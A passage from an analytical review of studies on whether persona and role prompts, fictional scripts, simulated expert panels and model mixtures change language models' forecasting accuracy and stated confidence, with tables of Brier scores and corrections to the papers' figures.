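| US dollar against the rouble | −15% | +70% |

The superforecasting assistant had the smaller percentage error on all six, with a median of about 18% against 63% for the biased assistant. On the hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind bitcoin, the biased assistant was closer if error is measured as a ratio. Its figure was too high by a factor of 1.57, while the superforecasting assistant's was too low by a factor of 1.96. The two measures disagree because percentage error can't exceed 100% for a low guess but has no limit for a high one.

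These results show that a prompt can greatly change GPT-4-Turbo's forecasts. They are weaker evidence that the model can imitate a poor forecaster, because the biased prompt contains an explicit instruction to give numbers that differ from the expected value. A model could follow that instruction by working out a sensible figure and then avoiding it. The researchers didn't report forecasts from GPT-4-Turbo without either prompt, so the superforecaster role may have contributed nothing to the gap. The six answers are quantities, not probabilities, so they have no Brier score and can't show whether the role improves calibration.

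### What the assistants did for their users

The experiment mainly tested whether the assistants helped people forecast. The analysis covers 991 participants, who forecast the same six quantities. Each had access to one of the two assistants or to a control, an older and weaker OpenAI model instructed not to forecast. They had to send it at least one message and could otherwise use it as they liked. The researchers trimmed extreme answers and divided each error by the control group's standard deviation on that question.

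The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). Although the biased assistant's own forecasts were much worse, the difference in error between the two groups of users wasn't significant (0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.11).

Much of this comes from one question, on the bitcoin hash rate, where the average error was 2.10 with the superforecasting assistant and 1.47 with the biased one. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant has the lower average error, 0.40 against 0.47, and the improvements over the control become 41% and 29%. The researchers suspect that many participants confused the hash rate with the price of bitcoin. The median answer in the biased assistant's group was five orders of magnitude higher, which happened to be closer to the true value. The superforecasting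 assistant is unlikely to have suggested the very low answers, since its own estimate was about half the true value. There is a good case for leaving the question out, but the researchers decided to do so only after seeing the results, and that decision determines which assistant looks better.

Even on the other five questions, users' errors didn't closely follow the assistants' errors. On commercial flights, the superforecasting assistant was off by 4% and the biased one by 46%, yet the average error was 0.15 for users of the superforecasting assistant and 0.03 for users of the biased one. The same reversal occurred on the stock index. Users evidently did more than copy the assistant's number, so their accuracy is a poor measure of the model's accuracy.

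The harm from the biased role is easier to see in the groups' median answers. With the hash rate excluded, these medians had an average error of 0.11 for the superforecasting group, 0.15 for the control and 0.28 for the biased group. Taking a median tends to cancel out individual mistakes, but not errors that everyone makes in the same direction. With the hash rate included, the order changes again and the biased group does best.

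None of these figures measures the benefit of a superforecaster persona. The control group used a weaker model that did not give numerical forecasts, so the 24% and 28% improvements combine the effects of a better model and of receiving numerical forecasts. There was also no group without an assistant.

### A direct prompt and a film script

Lu compared two prompts that draw on expert forecasters. One is the long superforecaster prompt, which asks directly for a probability. The other tells the model that it is "a talented script writer" and asks for a scene of under 150 words, set the day after the question resolves. In the scene, the statistician Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock look back on the event and say what probability their models had given it. Lu wanted to test a claim she had read, that fiction could draw out information that models don't give when asked directly.

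All 12 models received the same news articles under both prompts. Lu ran each prompt five times per question and scored the median answer. The table gives the Brier scores for her 334 main questions and the 130 questions in her held-out set. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is her name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Main, direct | Main, script | Held-out, direct | Held-out, script |
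|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.1352 | 0.1985 | 0.1375 | 0.1544 |
| o3-pro | 0.1386 | 0.2033 | 0.1307 | 0.1723 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1542 | 0.1842 | 0.1575 | 0.1693 |
| o4-mini | 0.1589 | 0.1977 | 0.1626 | 0.1981 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1798 | 0.2689 | 0.1840 | 0.2676 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.1810 | 0.2345 | 0.1801 | 0.2687 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1883 | 0.1940 | 0.1765 | 0.2127 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.1923 | 0.1871 | 0.1929 | 0.1898 |
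| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1947 | 0.2415 | 0.1891 | 0.2213 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1950 | 0.2454 | 0.1994 | 0.2273 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2066 | 0.2178 | 0.2145 | 0.1792 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.2743 | 0.3047 | 0.2781 | 0.3073 |

The script made 11 of the 12 models worse on the main set, by 0.040 on average, and 10 of the 12 worse on the held-out set, by 0.030. Both averages exceed ForecastBench's 0.025 gap between the general public and superforecasters. Qwen3-235B improved on both sets, but its gains of 0.005 and 0.003 are far too small to distinguish from no effect. Qwen3-32B improved only on the held-out set.

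Lu's comparison of o3 with human experts needs correcting because it sets the experts' median score per question against o3's average. Metaculus had paid forecasters with good records to answer some of the questions, and Lu reports that they beat o3, scoring 0.0225 against its 0.1352. The experts' medians for categories with an odd number of questions are all exact squares of whole percentages, such as 0.15² = 0.0225, as expected if each came from a single forecast. The experts' average was 0.1573 on the main set and 0.1222 on the held-out set. They answered only 157 of the main questions and 41 of the held-out ones, so these averages don't show whether o3 or the experts forecast better, but they don't support a sixfold gap.

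### Where the script lost accuracy

More than half of the average loss on the main set came from economics and finance questions, which made up only a quarter of the set. All 12 models did worse on them with the script, by 0.091 on average. (These figures correct for what appears to be a swap of o3-pro's two rows in Lu's breakdown by category.) Many of these questions split one quantity into ranges, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. A script that produces a confident yes or no for each range would do badly on them. But on the held-out set, scores on economics questions worsened by only 0.035, about the same as on the rest. The contrast is especially sharp for o3, whose economics score went from 0.1353 to 0.2937 on the main set but only from 0.1549 to 0.1562 on the held-out set.

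The spread of o3's errors also differs between the sets. Multiplying its standard error by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard deviation of its squared errors. On the main set this was about 0.18 with the direct prompt and 0.36 with the script. A forecaster with the script's average score who gave only 0% or 100% would have a standard deviation of 0.40, so many of the probabilities in o3's scripts must have been close to 0% or 100%, and some were at the wrong extreme. On the held-out set the standard deviation was 0.18 under both prompts. Lu suggests that the script's better held-out scores could be noise, but noise would rarely halve the spread. The true size of o3's loss therefore remains quite uncertain.

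The script pushed the Claude models the other way. Lu's calibration plots show both versions of Claude Sonnet giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. That much underconfidence adds (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 to the expected Brier score on those events. But underconfidence doesn't fully explain the results. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.2687 on the held-out set, worse than a constant 50% forecast, so its moves away from 50% must have made its score worse overall.

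### What changed besides the role

Lu's two prompts differ in too many ways to show that a role caused the loss of accuracy. The direct prompt makes the model the forecaster, while the script prompt makes it a writer whose characters are forecasters. The direct prompt asks about something that hasn't happened yet, but the script treats the event as past. The script also omits the direct prompt's advice on base rates and calibration, and its 150 words of dialogue leave little room to weigh evidence.

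Lack of space for reasoning is probably not the main cause. The reasoning models o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 can reason before they start the script, so the word limit should affect them less. But their average loss on the main set was 0.054, compared with 0.040 for all models. On the held-out set it was 0.030, the same as for all models.

The instruction about the experts' record seems more damaging. The script prompt says their models are "NEVER wrong on any topic". The characters have to give a probability above 50% if the event happened and below 50% if it didn't. Lu added the strong wording because the language models otherwise sometimes wrote scenes in which the experts regretted a bad forecast. Even well-calibrated forecasters end up on the wrong side of 50% fairly often, and a forecaster who is never wrong has no reason to give a moderate probability such as 70%.

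A model that follows these rules has to decide how the event turned out and then make up a probability to match. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A script in which the event always happens and Silver claims to have been certain of it has a worse expected score of 0.30, even though the writer picked the more likely ending. The prompt tells the model that 10% is very different from 0.1%, which may have reduced this effect. This explanation fits o3's near-certain answers on the main set, but not the Claude models' answers near 50%.

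The future setting may also cause trouble by itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that a model trained only on past text might treat a document dated in the future as fiction instead of trying to predict real events. Its evidence is anecdotal and concerns GPT-3.5, which seemed to write as if it were in the present even when told not to. If something similar happened in Lu's test, the models would have used the news articles as background and written what a screenwriter might plausibly make up.

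Separating the causes would require a script without the "never wrong" rule, a script in which two ordinary people discuss the event, and a direct prompt with no persona, which Lu didn't run. The comparison does show that putting famous forecasters into a prompt doesn't guarantee good forecasts, since Tetlock's name is in both of Lu's prompts.

### Stories about the Oscars and inflation

The idea that fiction helps models forecast comes from *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024). In the spring of 2023, they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021, on events from late 2021 and 2022. Their direct prompt lists the nominees for an Academy Award and asks which is most likely to win. Their story prompt asks for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research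 assistants ran each prompt 100 times between them. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the real winner.

| Award | Winner | Direct prompt | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

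GPT-3.5 did worse. Its stories favoured Smith and DeBose, but 83% gave Best Supporting Actor to J. K. Simmons and 69% gave Best Actress to Olivia Colman, neither of whom won.

These percentages are the share of runs in which the story ended a given way, not probabilities that the model stated. Tian and colleagues similarly estimated a model's distribution by drawing repeated answers. GPT-3.5's 83% for Simmons shows that a model can heavily favour one ending without good grounds. The 100 runs also don't amount to 100 tests, because they covered only five awards, all from one ceremony.

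Pham and Cunningham varied the speaker in their inflation and unemployment prompts, which brings their study closer to a comparison of roles. In one story an unnamed economist lectures to undergraduates, and in another the Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gives a speech. Both recite the monthly figures from September 2021 onwards. With the economist, GPT-4's inflation figures were mostly wrong, and the range of answers included the actual rate in only four months. With Powell, the answers covered a survey measure of consumers' inflation expectations in every month, but in eight months the actual rate was only among the outliers. The unemployment figures were more accurate, with a tight range that contained the true rate throughout.

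The gain on inflation came partly from a wide spread of answers, which covers many possible outcomes. For October 2021, the middle 90% of the fictional Powell's answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, even though the training data should have included figures up to August. The scripts also differ in more than the speaker, since Powell's speech is dated October 2022 and the lecture is undated.

### Why the two studies disagree

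Refusals explain a large part of the gains from stories. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to predict in almost half the runs and named several people in another 26%. It gave a single name only 26 times, and 19 of those were Smith. Its single answers were therefore right 73% of the time, compared with 97% in the stories. Most of the improvement from 19% to 97% came from getting the model to give a single name. For Best Actress, the same adjustment raises the direct prompt's accuracy from 13% to about 22%, still well below the stories' 42%. The direct prompts produced no forecasts of inflation or unemployment, so there is no baseline for judging the stories' accuracy on those questions. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to avoid predictions.

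Models rarely refused Lu's direct prompt. The only exceptions she reports are nine questions about China and Taiwan, which the DeepSeek models didn't answer because of censorship. A fictional script can't help by getting around a refusal when the model already answers.

The two studies also measure performance differently. Pham and Cunningham wanted to make the model choose one outcome, and they counted correct picks. Always picking the more likely of two outcomes gives the most correct picks on average, but claiming certainty about each pick gives a worse Brier score than reporting honest probabilities. A story could therefore increase the number of correct picks while worsening the Brier score, without changing the information available to the model.

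Leakage is harder to judge because the research assistants asked about the Oscars in April and May 2023, more than a year after the ceremony. Pham and Cunningham checked whether the models could name the 2022 college basketball champions, winning lottery numbers and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. The models failed under every prompt, so they probably didn't have live access to the web. But later rounds of training could still have added a few widely reported facts, the risk that Karger and colleagues describe, and Oscar winners appear in far more text than lottery numbers do. If the result was in GPT-4's training data, that would easily explain why GPT-4 picked Kotsur 100 times out of 100 and GPT-3.5 picked him only twice.

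Leakage explains the other results less well. If GPT-4's training data had included reports of the ceremony, its stories should have named the Best Picture winner, *CODA*, but they did so only 18% of the time. Leaked inflation statistics should have pulled Powell's figures towards the actual rate, but his figures were closer to what consumers had expected. Leakage may have helped with some of the Oscars but probably not with inflation. Where it did help, the stories improved the model's recall, not its forecasting. Lu's questions all resolved after the models' published cutoffs, so her models had much less to recall.

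The kind of question might matter too. Awards depend on opinion, and much had been written about the films and actors before the cutoff. In Lu's closest category, arts and recreation, seven of the 12 models did better with the script on the main set. But that set has only 16 such questions, and eight models did worse on the six in the held-out set. GPT-4o, the model in her test most similar to GPT-4, did worse with the script on both sets. The evidence for stories is even weaker in economics, where the script hurt Lu's models the most on the main set and Pham and Cunningham's economist was mostly wrong about inflation.

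Lu also supplied up to 30 news summaries per question, and a good forecast depended on using them, whereas Pham and Cunningham gave their models almost no information about 2022. The exception was a version of Powell's speech that mentions Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the embargo on Russian oil and gas. Although this news was true and relevant, that version made GPT-4's figures for both inflation and unemployment less accurate.

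## Simulated panels of economists and risk experts

The tests described so far gave a model one role at a time. Other researchers collect dozens to thousands of expert biographies, have one model answer the same questions in the role of each expert, and take the mean or median of the answers. They then compare the result with a human panel's forecast or with the actual outcome.

A simulated panel could be useful even though a single superforecaster persona made no measurable difference to accuracy. Averaging many people's forecasts cancels out some of their mistakes, and averaging one model's forecasts could do the same if each panelist's biography led the model to make different mistakes.

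A simulated panel could agree perfectly with human experts by repeating their errors, so measuring its accuracy requires comparing its estimates with outcomes, not just with the experts' estimates.

### 2,368 biographies and the ECB survey

Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks a panel of professional economists to forecast inflation, core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), GDP growth and unemployment in the euro area. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of this survey, from early 2013 to spring 2025.

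They took their biographies from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of people. They kept those that mentioned monetary policy, then removed near-duplicates and any that named a real person. GPT-4o mini then filtered out biographies that had no link to the euro area, contained little about monetary policy or included an opinion. This left 2,368 biographies. One describes a political economist who studies how fiscal and monetary policy affect growth and is interested in what the eurozone means for its more indebted members.

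Besides the biography, each prompt contained the date, the latest economic data, the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round and the full text of the ECB's latest policy statement. The model gave figures for the current year, the next two years and a longer horizon. Each of the study's 118,400 "forecasts" (2,368 biographies times 50 rounds) is a whole questionnaire with up to 16 numbers. As a control, the researchers also ran the prompt without a biography 100 times per round, adding 5,000 questionnaires.

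For each question, they compared the median answer's error with and without biographies. The average difference was 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). Dividing this by the t-value of about 1 gives a standard error of about 0.01. Even allowing for rounding, an effect of more than about 0.04 points in either direction is unlikely, compared with the panel's typical error of about 0.65 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the four rounds in a year mostly forecast the same annual figures.

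The direction of the difference is unclear. Iadisernia and Camassa define it as the error with biographies minus the error without them, so 0.01 would mean biographies made the forecasts slightly worse. But they give a t-value of −1.02, which would mean biographies made the forecasts slightly better, so one of the two signs must be wrong.

The simulated economists also disagreed with each other far less than the human ones did. The table shows the standard deviation of the forecasts in a typical round, in percentage points.

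| Forecast | Simulated panel | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| GDP growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.046 | 0.296 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

On most questions, at least half of the simulated economists gave exactly the same number in a typical round.

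The design probably contributed to this uniformity. Every simulated economist started from the previous round's median. The biographies describe research interests, not views on where the economy is heading, and the neutrality filter removed people who sounded optimistic, sceptical or critical, who were the most likely to disagree with the rest.

Even the remaining disagreement may not come from the biographies. The researchers set the temperature to 1, so the same prompt can produce different answers. They compared the simulated panel's spread with the human panel's, but not with that of the 100 runs without a biography.

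The study tests the value of a biography rather than the expert role, because even the control prompt describes the model as a participant in the ECB survey. It also can't show whether personas improve calibration or Brier scores, because Iadisernia and Camassa collected only point forecasts, although the ECB also asks its panel for probabilities.

Comparing medians could hide effects on individual forecasts, for example if some biographies raised the forecast and others lowered it by the same amount. But the forecasts varied so little that most biographies can't have moved them by more than a few hundredths of a point.

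A more serious problem is that only six of the 50 rounds took place after GPT-4o's training data ended. The outcomes of the other 44 may have been in that data, which would leave little room for a biography to improve the forecasts. The test of biographies pools all 50 rounds, and the six later ones would be too few to give a clear answer by themselves.

### Real biographies and the US survey

Iadisernia and Camassa describe their result as partly at odds with an earlier study of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. That study, *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4o mini the biographies of the survey's real participants. The bank names most of them on its website, and the researchers looked up their careers on LinkedIn and personal websites. Each prompt gives a forecaster's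 name, university, degree, job, employer and country of origin. As in the ECB study, it also includes current data and the previous round's median forecasts.

The researchers simulated every survey from 1999 to 2023, then removed information from the prompt in stages. The table shows the average error over 22 economic variables, divided by the error with the full prompt. A value of 1.14 means errors were 14% larger.

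| Removed from the prompt | Current quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Biographies and current data | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Biographies, current data and past medians | 8.88 | 2.52 |

The biographies mattered far less than the economic information. Even the 14% and 6% averages are probably too high, because one variable, real consumer spending, distorts both. With the full prompt, the simulated panel's spending estimates for the current quarter were off by an average of $1,393 billion, compared with $91 billion for the human panel. Removing the current data as well as the biographies cut that error by 93%, so something in the data probably caused it. Without this variable, removing the biographies raises error by an average of 11% for the current quarter and 3% four quarters ahead.

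Five of the 44 individual differences were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about two. In all five, errors were smaller with the biographies. Four quarters ahead, errors were larger without the biographies for 16 of the 22 variables and smaller for only four. The biographies may therefore help slightly, but many of the variables move together, and several are components of GDP, so these aren't 22 independent tests.

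The apparent conflict with the ECB study shrinks further when the comparison covers only the variables both surveys include. The next table shows how much the forecast errors in Hansen and colleagues' study changed when they removed the biographies. The figures are in percentage points, except those for GDP, which are percentages of its average level. A positive number means the biographies helped.

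| Variable | Current quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Inflation | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| Core inflation | −0.11 | +0.07 |
| Real GDP | +0.10 | +0.15 |

For the current quarter, inflation forecasts were better without biographies. Of these eight differences, only the 0.02 for unemployment is statistically significant. The ECB result is also compatible with an improvement of about 3%, since that would be only 0.02 points on a typical error of 0.65 points.

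If the biographies did help more in the US study, the type of control doesn't explain why. The "generic" prompt also begins by giving the model the role of survey participant, so neither study tests the effect of that role.

Using real people is a more plausible explanation. A name could lead the model to draw on that forecaster's public statements, and the ECB study excluded biographies with names. However, Hansen and colleagues also tried longer biographies without names and report that their main conclusions held, though they didn't publish the numbers. The choice of model could matter too, but Iadisernia and Camassa saw similar behaviour in preliminary runs with GPT-4o mini.

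The number of runs may explain part of the panel's apparent benefit. A median of many answers varies less than a single answer, and the simulated panel had roughly 50 members per quarter. Hansen and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the generic prompt. If they ran it only a few times, its median would be noisier, and some of its extra error would come from that noise. Noise adds proportionally more to small errors, which would fit the larger apparent benefit for the current quarter, where errors are usually smallest.

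Much of the disagreement between the two papers is due to wording. In their introduction, Hansen and colleagues list biographies among the inputs key to accurate forecasts. In conference slides from November 2025, they say only that omitting biographies "slightly increases errors".

Their reason for using biographies is also a better argument for expecting agreement with the human panel than for expecting accuracy. They argue that forecasters have systematic biases that depend partly on education, experience and age, and that a biography helps the model capture these biases. Reproducing them should make a simulated panel more like the human one, but it won't make the forecasts more accurate. The model would have to correct the biases to improve accuracy, and the prompt contains no instruction to do that.

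The two studies also differ on how much the simulated experts disagree. In a summary on Horton's website, Hansen and colleagues report that their panel reproduces the spread of the human forecasts. But some of the variation in the simulated forecasts seems to come from mistakes. US housing starts ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 million a year over the period, yet the standard deviation of the simulated forecasts one quarter ahead was 57.6 million larger than that of the human forecasts. Some answers were probably in thousands instead of millions. Such answers barely affect a median, but they make a panel look more diverse than it is.

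### Security experts and superforecasters

Both survey studies relied mainly on models from 2024. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested personas on two newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It automated the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates independently, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning and then revise their estimates. Each panel had five simulated experts, and a language model wrote the summaries.

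In one test, Lorenz and Fritz used a simulated panel to repeat a study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, who had asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from an AI model. The experts answered for five levels of AI ability, assuming a 25% chance of success without AI. Lorenz and Fritz first wrote five personas with different backgrounds, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. They then replaced all five personas with uniform superforecasters that emphasised calibrated reasoning over knowledge of security.

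The replacement moved the panel's average estimates by 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Opus 4.1. The two human panels in the original study differed by 16.6 points.

Both versions of the simulated panel used personas, so the test can't show what either set of roles contributed. Random variation could also account for part of the 3.0 and 1.9 points, because two runs with identical personas would differ somewhat, and Lorenz and Fritz don't say by how much.

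The choice of model mattered more than the personas. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human panel's by 5.0 points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two models' estimates must therefore have differed by at least 7.8 points on average, more than twice the effect of changing the personas.

A second test, on the risk of ransomware attacks, measured how much estimates varied with the persona and with the model. Before the simulated experts saw each other's reasoning, estimates differed by 2.4 points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After discussion, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

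None of these figures measures accuracy, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Agreement with human experts can't establish accuracy either, because the experts disagree so much among themselves. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of the first human panel, so it must have been at least 11.6 points away from the second.

Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy separately, using benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. They gave the simulated panel the other agents' results and asked it to estimate a missing success rate. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other results. Every panel used expert personas, so the test shows that the method can work on such questions but not whether the personas help.

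As in the US survey study, removing information worsened the estimates much more than changing or removing a persona did. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between the estimates and the true success rates fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another.

### Why near-identical experts add little

Suppose a panel has k members whose errors have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

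σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below ρσ² however large the panel is. If the errors are uncorrelated, five members reduce the variance by 80%. With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce it by 40% and thousands reduce it by 50%. With a correlation of 0.95, five members reduce it by only 4% and 2,368 by 5%. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses the same assumption of equally correlated errors to study how the benefit of averaging grows with the size of the US survey panel.

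Simulated experts that run on the same model can misread a question in the same way. One question in the ransomware study asked how much victims would pay, meaning the average among those who pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. Despite their different professional backgrounds, four of the five experts in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. More experts on the same model would probably have made the same mistake. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

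A second formula shows the benefit of disagreement on a single question. Write pᵢ for each member's forecast, p̄ for their average and y for the outcome. Then

(p̄ − y)² = (1/k) Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/k) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of a panel's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so averaging does not improve accuracy when all members give the same forecast.

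In the ECB study, the standard deviation of forecasts of next year's inflation was 0.041 points for the simulated economists and 0.243 for the human ones. Squaring these gives a benefit from averaging of about 0.002 for the simulated panel and 0.06 for the human panel. The human benefit is 35 times as large. (The study used medians, so these figures only indicate the scale.)

Even so, the human panel forecast next year's inflation no better than the simulated panel, with an error of 1.00 points against 0.95. Both panels were usually wrong by much more than their members disagreed, which suggests that the members shared most of the error. The simulated panel's prompt also included the human median from the previous round, so it already had much of the benefit of averaging dozens of real people's forecasts.

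### Mixing models instead of biographies

A forecaster limited to five answers per question could get them from five different models instead of five personas. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best mixture of models on 113 yes/no questions from a spring 2025 Metaculus tournament. They used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller OpenAI model that they had trained for forecasting. Each model received research gathered for the question.

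The best team of five answers had two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 each.

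Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was valuable because its forecasts were less like those of the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar answers that either could largely replace the other, and combining the two gained at most 0.6 points over the better one. Using different models therefore doesn't guarantee much diversity in the forecasts.

The gains are small. A forecaster would gain about 1.7 points on this scale by raising the probability on the correct answer from 70% to 70.8%. The researchers give no confidence intervals. They also chose the best of 101 possible teams using the same questions they scored it on, so the advantage is probably overstated. Their search allowed at most three answers from any one model, which ruled out single-model teams, so it proves little by itself that the winning team was mixed.

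Aitchison and colleagues didn't test personas, and neither they nor Lorenz and Fritz compared the accuracy of five personas on one model with that of one answer from each of five models. The ransomware study allows a rough estimate of the difference. Its personas differed by 2.4 percentage points, and averaging two probabilities that far apart gives a Brier score about 0.00014 lower than the average of their separate scores. Its models differed by 4.8 points, which raises the gain to about 0.0006. The gain is four times as large because it grows with the square of the disagreement, but both gains are tiny compared with the 0.025 gap between the general public and superforecasters on ForecastBench.

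More extreme personas could create more disagreement, but the second formula also includes the members' average error. The deliberately biased forecaster that Schoenegger, Park and colleagues built would disagree with a careful one. Including it would improve the average forecast only if its errors offset the careful forecaster's errors by enough to make up for their own size.

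## Personas and stated confidence in factual answers

A yes/no forecast combines which outcome the model considers more likely and how sure it is into one number. On a factual question, the model can give an answer and a confidence separately, such as "Canberra" and "90%", so researchers can score the answer without considering the confidence. If a persona raises the confidence but the model gets no more answers right, the model only sounds more certain. If the model does get more answers right, the persona has helped it use knowledge it already had. The answers are also known in advance, so a test can cover thousands of questions without waiting for events.

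### Separating confidence from accuracy

Let c be a model's average stated confidence and a the share of its answers that are right. Its overconfidence is c − a, and a new prompt changes this by

Δ(c − a) = Δc − Δa

A model can become better calibrated with little change in its stated confidence. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on school maths problems. With a plain prompt, it got 28% right and its expected calibration error was 0.66. When they asked it to reason step by step, it got 80.3% right and the error fell to 0.10. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding accuracy and calibration error gives its average confidence, which was about 94% before and 90% after, so nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from better answers.

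Because calibration error ignores resolution, researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidences score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On the same maths problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its AUROC was 0.5 because identical confidences can't separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a persona that lowered every confidence by ten percentage points would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

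### A confident GPT and a cautious GPT

Xiong and colleagues also ran an early test of roles on ChatGPT as of June 2023. They added either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" to the start of a prompt that asked for reasoning, an answer and a confidence.

The model's stated confidences looked almost the same in the two roles. In the confident role, it got 71.0% of the answers right, with a calibration error of 0.274 and an AUROC of 0.568. In the cautious role, the calibration error was 0.281 and the AUROC was 0.595. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the roles had no significant effect on accuracy, calibration or discrimination. Calibration was slightly worse in the cautious role, but they give no confidence intervals, and differences this small could easily be noise.

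The confident role could hardly raise average confidence, which was already about 98% (71.0% plus 0.274). The cautious role had plenty of room to lower it but did not, so its result is more informative.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models state high confidence because they copy the way people talk about being sure. In their tests, most stated confidences were between 80% and 100% and were multiples of five. Later training may strengthen this habit. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used in training with human feedback favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer. One sentence about being cautious may be too weak to undo this habit.

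### Experts, laypeople and demographic roles

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found a clearer effect. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, ten at a time. The questions ranged from high-school level to ones written by PhD holders and PhD students. One prompt had the model answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. A separate prompt asked how many of the ten that person would get right, without asking for answers.

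In Xu and colleagues' study, all three models gave higher confidence estimates for the expert than for themselves, and lower ones for the layman. Their accuracy stayed about the same in every role. The sizes of the shifts in confidence appear only in charts, so they are less well documented than the direction.

The wording of the confidence prompt changes what this result means. To get answers, the researchers tell the model "You are" followed by a role. To get confidence, they describe a person called A, an expert or a layman in the subject, and ask how many questions A can answer. The model is therefore predicting someone else's test result, and a higher number for the expert is sensible because real experts do beat laypeople. It counts as overconfidence only because the researchers compare it with how many questions the model itself got right.

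Their formula makes this easy to see. They define "overplacement" as

(c_role − a_role) − (c_self − a_self)

When the role doesn't change accuracy, the two accuracy terms (a) cancel, leaving c_role − c_self, the difference between two estimates. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, more accurately describes the comparison as one between the models' assessment of themselves and their "assessment of experts and laymen".

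A further experiment did ask in the first person. The prompt told the model that it belonged to a particular race, gender and age group, and asked how many of the ten questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude gave estimates below their actual scores for every group. Their estimates were lower for women than for men, and lower for people aged 18–24 or over 55 than for those in between. GPT-4o's estimates barely varied. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the models. (The findings on race are harder to use. The introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but the conclusion lists them among the underconfident ones.)

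In these first-person tests, Llama and Claude seem to have answered without limiting themselves to the role's knowledge, then estimated how well an ordinary member of the group would do. A user who assigns an expert role could instead get higher stated confidence in the same answers, but Xu and colleagues didn't test an expert's confidence in the first person.

### Why the role tests disagree

| Study | Role | Whose answers the confidence is about | When the model gives it | Effect on confidence |
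|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Confident or cautious GPT | Its own | With the answer | Almost none |
| Xu and colleagues | Expert or layman | Another person's | Without answering | Higher for experts, lower for laymen |
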